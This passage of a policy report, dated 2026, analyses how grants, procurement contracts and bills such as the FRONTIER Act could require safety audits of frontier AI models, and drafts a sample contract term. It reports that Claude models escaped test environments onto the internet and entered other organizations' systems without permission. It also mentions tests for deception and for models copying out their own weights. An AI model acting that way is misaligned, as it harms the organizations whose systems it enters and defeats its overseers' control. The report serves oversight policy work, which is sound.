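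California accepted the BEAD funding but disputed the condition. It still wanted to enforce net neutrality and its "carrier of last resort" rules, which require a phone company to serve everyone in its area (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). A letter from the state's utilities commission did not change NTIA's position (Neenan, 2026, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*).

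California may have decided that it could take the money now and dispute the terms later. A frontier developer could do the same with a safety condition it considers unlawful, but it would risk a False Claims Act case if it falsely certified compliance. California's choice also suggests that NTIA could get some states to sign an AI condition by attaching it to a grant they were about to receive. Those states might still not comply, and California gave notice of its objections when it signed.

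### State governments as customers

States can also set AI terms in their own contracts, as California set out to do with a 2026 order by Governor Newsom. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reports that California has enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, so it would lose the most if Congress or the courts overturned such laws. Its purchasing power could then matter more, because Trump's legislative proposal was supposed to exempt state procurement.

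Purchasing terms also have some legal protection. The administration's task force can argue that a state AI law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce. That argument usually fails when the state is buying with its own money, because courts then treat the state much like any other customer.

The protection weakens when a state uses contracts to control what companies do outside those contracts. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin law that barred repeat violators of federal labor law from state business for three years, because the state was punishing companies for conduct that Congress had already regulated. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), it struck down a Massachusetts law restricting purchases from companies that did business in Burma, because the law conflicted with federal sanctions.

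Both cases depended on an existing federal policy, as did the ruling against President Clinton's order on replacing strikers. A state that refused to buy from developers that don't test all their models would therefore have a stronger legal position while Congress has no law on such testing.

Local governments have tried to increase their leverage by asking vendors the same questions. San José, California, leads the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that share contract documents. Vendors use the coalition's "AI FactSheet" to describe their training and test data, how well the system performs, its biases and the conditions in which it works badly. A shared form saves vendors from filling in a different one for every city and helps small agencies that have no AI specialists.

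But vendors complete the form themselves, and it concerns the product the agency is considering. A frontier developer could answer every question accurately without changing how it trains, secures or releases its models. The number of agencies that use the form doesn't show whether the form has changed what vendors test.

### Semiconductor subsidies

A grant can restrict parts of a company's business that it doesn't fund, as federal chip subsidies do. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in incentives for semiconductor factories in the United States. For ten years, a company that takes this money generally can't significantly expand its chipmaking in China or certain other countries, with exceptions for some older types of chip. If it does, the Commerce Department can recover the full award.

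This is a conduct requirement, since it restricts factories that the subsidy didn't pay for, though Congress meant it to protect national security and American manufacturing rather than to make AI safer. It has advantages that an AI condition would lack, because individual awards run to billions of dollars and a chip factory takes years to build and is very hard to hide. Outsiders can see far less of a training run, so enforcing a similar condition on how developers train their models would require access to their computing records.

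### Amounts, requirements and durability

| Policy | What is at stake | What the recipient must do | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center leases under Executive Order 14141 | Federal sites at market rent | Secure models at the site and help the government evaluate them | Revoked after six months, probably before any lease |
| AI condition on broadband money | At most about $21 billion across all states | Avoid AI laws the administration considers onerous | As long as the order stands, though NTIA had made no final decision by June 2026 |
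| Condition 50 | $1.42 billion for California | Stop enforcing state broadband rules against funded providers | 14 years, if it survives legal challenges |
| State and city contract terms | The value of each AI purchase | Mostly describe or test the product sold | Until the contract ends or officials change the terms |
| CHIPS Act restriction | $39 billion in incentives | Limit chipmaking in certain countries | 10 years, under a statute |

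The size of the fund matters less than whether a recipient expects to lose money by refusing. The $21 billion tied to the AI condition is about fifteen times California's construction grant, yet Illinois lawmakers passed their AI bill while that money was under threat, and California accepted Condition 50 on paper. NTIA had not finished the AI condition, so Illinois could reasonably doubt that it would ever apply, while California had already received an offer and faced a deadline to answer it.

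Conditions are durable when they are written into a statute or a signed agreement. A President who wants lasting safety duties on AI developers but can't get a law through Congress would therefore need to sign leases or grants early in a term. Biden's order needed about a year between the search for sites and the start of construction, but he signed it with less than a week left in his term.

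## Proposals to require safety testing for federal contracts

In May 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked President Trump to withhold federal contracts from large AI developers until their newest models had passed a safety review. The group's president, Brad Carson, signed the request, *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed officials because it could make complex cyberattacks easier and quicker, according to Reuters' *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (2026).

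### The plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation

The review would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million on computing to train frontier models in the past 12 months, or that builds frontier models and earns at least $500 million a year from AI. Affiliates would count together, so a company couldn't avoid review by splitting itself up. Carson preferred to set thresholds for companies rather than models because a model's abilities now depend partly on the software around it and the computing it uses, so a threshold based on the model alone could soon be out of date.

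Reviewers would test whether models give dangerous help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Carson also suggested checking whether models deceive their overseers, copy themselves, manipulate people or automate AI research.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office formerly called the AI Safety Institute, would develop the tests. To win federal contracts, a developer would have to complete them and get a "greenlight for release." Carson didn't specify who would give the greenlight, what score would earn it, or whether agencies could still buy a developer's older models if a new one were rejected.

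A developer that refused would lose its federal business, which for Anthropic is around 1% of revenue. Carson evidently didn't expect this to be enough, because he also asked Trump to require reports on cyber and weapons risks under the Defense Production Act, and to work with Congress on a Commerce Department office that could impose fines. Loesel (2026) recalls in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that President Biden had used the same act to make developers share safety test results, in an order that Trump rescinded within hours of returning to office.

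By August, Americans for Responsible Innovation was focusing on legislation. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes binding federal rules for a handful of developers. The rules would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed them. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the group argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

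### Bills and think-tank designs

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on June 2 that covers only the military. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would bar the Pentagon from deploying AI for "high-consequence" purposes, such as lethal targeting or autonomous weapons, until a senior official confirmed in writing that the department had tested it. The department would also have to review the legal issues, document known failures and plan for a breakdown. It would normally have to notify Congress 15 days before the first deployment.

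These requirements apply to use, but the bill's definition of an incident also covers the developer's own operations. It includes theft of model weights, attempts by a model to copy its own weights out, and newly discovered abilities related to chemical or biological weapons. These events count as incidents even when they involve models the Pentagon doesn't buy.

Congress has already required a Pentagon team to develop a framework for assessing AI, with performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Contracting officers could take contract terms from that framework.

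The Federation of American Scientists is concerned that the same agency may both write a test and grade it. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. The centers' agreements with the government restrict their other work, so they don't depend on fees from the developers they would assess.

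| Proposal | Coverage | Tests | Judge | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, May 2026 | Developers above the spending or revenue threshold | Cyber and weapons abilities, possibly others | Not settled, with CAISI at least advising | Federal contracts |
| U.S. Senate bill, June 2026 | High-consequence military uses | Performance and reliability in realistic conditions | A senior Pentagon official | The Pentagon can't deploy the system for that use |
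| CSET, Biden era | Federal AI suppliers, sorted by risk | Compliance with risk management standards | Outside auditors, with final approval by the government | Federal contracts |
| Federation of American Scientists, October 2026 | Developers that join the voluntary federal framework | Advanced cyber abilities | Research centers assess, and cleared agencies decide | No penalty |

CSET's proposal would also require suppliers, through contract rules, to report AI incidents, and would let agencies share the reports. Without sharing, a flaw that one agency discovers could keep affecting the others.

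### Voluntary testing and the September accord

Developers already let the government test some models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. A contract could require this cooperation, so a developer could no longer withdraw when it expected a bad result.

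On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), which told security agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps select.

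The order does not authorize any mandatory license or permit for releasing a model. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary in form" but describes it as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before deployment. A contract term requiring safety testing would not be a license, because a developer could give up the contract and still release its model. But the order provides no legal authority for such a term, so an agency would need to rely on another source.

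The government has also used compulsion. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that in June the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company strengthened their security. In August the White House reviewed its evaluation framework with leading companies but declined to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

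Federal contracts were part of this pressure. In May, *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight* (Whitford, 2026) described them as the administration's mechanism of influence for the time being. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that large technology companies were pitching ideas in August to keep receiving contracts. These companies may value federal business more than its share of their revenue suggests, but the government had also just taken a rival's models off the market, which gave them other reasons to cooperate.

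On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives its four layers of safeguards:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
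2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives the reports.

The accord came after Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and after OpenAI and Meta reported testing incidents of their own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

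Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it creates no legal requirements. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility," as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. None of the four layers requires a company to send the auditor's findings to the government or delay a model that does badly. The auditor checks whether the company's controls work as intended, so weak controls could pass if they work as designed.

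An agency could make much of the accord binding by copying the four layers into a contract and requiring the company to certify that it follows them. The signatories would find it awkward to object to promises they had already made in public. A company that certified compliance without ever hiring an outside auditor would risk a False Claims Act case, not just embarrassment.

### A sample contract term

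The following term goes further than the accord. It requires an outside audit of every frontier model, whether or not the government buys it.

1. The developer will not release a frontier model until a government-approved outside auditor has tested it and finished a report.
2. The auditor will test whether the model gives dangerous help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and whether it evades human control. The auditor will also check how well the developer protects the model's weights.
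3. The government will receive the full report and test results at least 14 days before release.
4. The developer will report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, whichever of its models caused it.
5. If the developer violates this term, agencies will place no new orders until it complies. After 60 days they may end the contract.
6. Only the head of an agency can waive this term. The waiver must be in writing, last no more than 90 days and go to Congress with the reasons.
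7. A contractor that supplies another company's frontier model must show that the model's developer has accepted this term.

Because it governs models the government doesn't buy, this term would be much safer in court if Congress authorized it.

#### Scope

The spending and revenue thresholds in Carson's letter could determine which developers the term covers. Deciding what counts as a new model is harder, because a developer could try to avoid a new audit by retraining its model and calling the result an update. The contract could instead require a new audit whenever an update raises the model's score on a test of dangerous abilities by more than a set amount. The developer would have to run that test on every update, but could automate most of the work.

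The contract also needs to define "release", because a company might give a model to 500 business customers for six months and call it a preview. The definition could include access by anyone outside the company except auditors, government testers and researchers hired to look for flaws.

Even this definition leaves out models that employees use internally. Claude's break-ins began in test environments, so an audit just before release would have come too late to prevent them. The contract term would also have to require a separate check of the test environment before the developer connects a new model to the internet.

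#### Evidence

The developer might give the auditor a weaker version of the model than the one it plans to release. The auditor can guard against this by recording a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer would then certify that the released model has the same fingerprint. But the same weights can behave differently if the developer changes the filters or gives the model new tools, so the auditor should record those settings too.

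A developer that can choose its auditor may look for a lenient one. The government could instead assign an auditor from an approved list, or use a federal research center. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, contains details that would be useful in writing such a contract term. According to PolicyRisk, the bill would license auditors, require them to be independent of the AI industry and give them timely access to unredacted documents. The developer would have 14 days to respond to an assessment, and the auditor would then have seven days to give an opinion on the response.

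The sample term sets no passing score, so a developer could receive a terrible report, wait 14 days and release the model anyway. The government would at least know about the danger and could warn hospitals or banks, or stop buying from the company. A required score would offer more protection but would be harder to defend in court.

Incident reports have a similar weakness because the developer decides what is "serious." A list of examples would limit that discretion. Gillibrand's definition includes attempted theft of model weights and the discovery of a major vulnerability, so a developer would have to report a theft attempt even if it failed.

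#### Remedy

For the requirement to work, losing federal contracts has to cost a developer more than delaying a release for safety testing. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $185 million a day. If a new model would add 5%, or roughly $9.2 million a day, a 14-day delay would cost about $129 million, and two such delays in a quarter would cost $258 million. If government sales were 1% of revenue, they would bring in $170 million a quarter. On these assumptions, the company would do better to give up government sales than to delay its releases.

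The 5% figure is only an illustration, and some customers would buy two weeks later. The government can also shorten the delay by having the auditor work while the developer runs its own tests and while agencies have early access under the June order. If the report is ready two weeks before the planned release date, the developer loses no time.

Stopping new orders is a more believable threat than canceling everything, because an agency could keep using the product it has while it looks for another. A developer may still doubt that the agency will follow through. An automatic suspension would help, because the agency would have to justify a waiver to Congress to avoid it.

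#### Waiver

Agencies need some way to waive the audit requirement in an emergency, for instance if an unaudited model is the only one that can find the flaw attackers are using against a power grid. But an agency that depends on one supplier might keep renewing the waiver every 90 days. The contract clause could allow only one renewal and require the developer to finish the audit while the waiver is in effect. The waiver could also cover only the agency's own use of the model, leaving the ban on public release in force.

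#### Flow-down

The sample term names the developer directly. Without the seventh clause, a developer could avoid the term by selling only through a cloud company. GSA's current clause appears to leave that gap open.

This is a problem for open-weight models, because a contractor can download them without dealing with the developer. The contractor could pay for an audit of the downloaded model instead, and agencies could publish a list of audited models so that contractors don't each pay for the same audit. But auditing one model would not affect the developer's other releases.

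### Objections and replies

Testing rules could favor the largest companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller AI labs were unhappy with the unpublished federal framework. A company can't prepare for a test it doesn't know, and larger rivals were present when officials discussed this one. Carson's thresholds would exempt most small developers, and publishing the requirements would help those that grow large enough to be covered. Small contractors that resell a frontier model would still have paperwork, but they could rely on the developer's audit. However, the exemption could miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply by improving on someone else's open weights.

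Audits could also slow the government's access to new technology. This is a serious concern in cybersecurity, where agencies and hospitals need good tools before attackers get them. Under the June order, however, agencies can get a covered model before other trusted partners, who can get it before the public. An audit requirement that applies only to public release would preserve this early access. The objection would be much stronger if agencies had to wait for the audit before using the model.

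The risk of political misuse is harder to answer. An official who can withhold approval can punish a company for its politics and call it a safety decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports government testing, complains that the administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria."

Carson proposed several safeguards, including a public catalog of test methods and findings, audits by the Government Accountability Office, and a rule that reviewers must step aside if their agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the company. The recusal rule would apparently stop the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, from judging Anthropic's models for now, because the department is still fighting the company in court. The rule would be less effective against a president who told a different agency what to decide. The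 sample term gives officials less power than a greenlight would, because an outside auditor writes the report and the developer can release the model regardless of the findings.

Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the Preventing AI Censorship Act, a House bill. The bill would let citizens sue when federal employees try to make an AI provider limit its model's answers, training or users in ways that violate the First Amendment. If Congress passed it, contract safety terms that required models to refuse certain requests would probably attract lawsuits.

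The last objection is that contracts miss models the government never buys. The sample term covers all of a supplier's models, but it doesn't apply to a developer that has no federal contracts or gives them up. It also does little about a model that a company keeps for its own research. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). A contract could require the same disclosure, but only from companies that sign it.

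### What legislation can do that a contract can't

A law can apply to every developer, including those that don't want government money. The FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would make large frontier developers publish a safety framework and undergo an independent compliance audit every year. The largest would also need outside assessments of catastrophic risk at least every six months. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would instead cover any model that took more than 10^26 calculations to train (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*), so it would not cover a developer that reached dangerous abilities with less computing.

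Legislation can also impose much larger penalties than the loss of all government sales, which would cost Anthropic roughly $1.8 million a day in revenue. The FRONTIER Act provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking its general rules, and up to $10 million in connection with orders to stop a dangerous model. Willful violations could also be crimes.

Under the sample contract term, a contracting officer can stop buying a model but can't make the company turn it off for everyone else. The proposed orders from the Commerce Secretary would fill this gap, the largest in the term. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could restrict its development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for 90 days on a final one.

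The FRONTIER Act would license auditors rather than individual models, and developers would not need advance permission for an ordinary release. Licensing models would let regulators block one without first finding that a catastrophe was imminent. A contract can give them that power only over companies that agree to it. Licensing models would also give officials even more opportunity for the political misuse that critics fear.

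Congress can offer legal protections that an agency cannot put in a contract. Representative Sam Liccardo previewed a bill that would shield developers from state liability law if CAISI found that their models met the best safety practices, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). For a company worried about huge lawsuits, this shield could be worth far more than federal sales. Another bill on Steptoe's list would create an antitrust exemption for AI companies that coordinate to delay or limit the release of high-risk models. Without that exemption, competitors that agreed to wait for each other's audits might face an antitrust case.

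Federal law can also override state law, which has divided possible supporters. Democrats and safety groups criticized an earlier House proposal for blocking state AI laws, while Republicans said its rules could hurt innovation, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new transparency requirements about catastrophic risks from frontier AI.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In August, one of the bill's supporters, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The bill will expire if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, has already asked the next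 Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).
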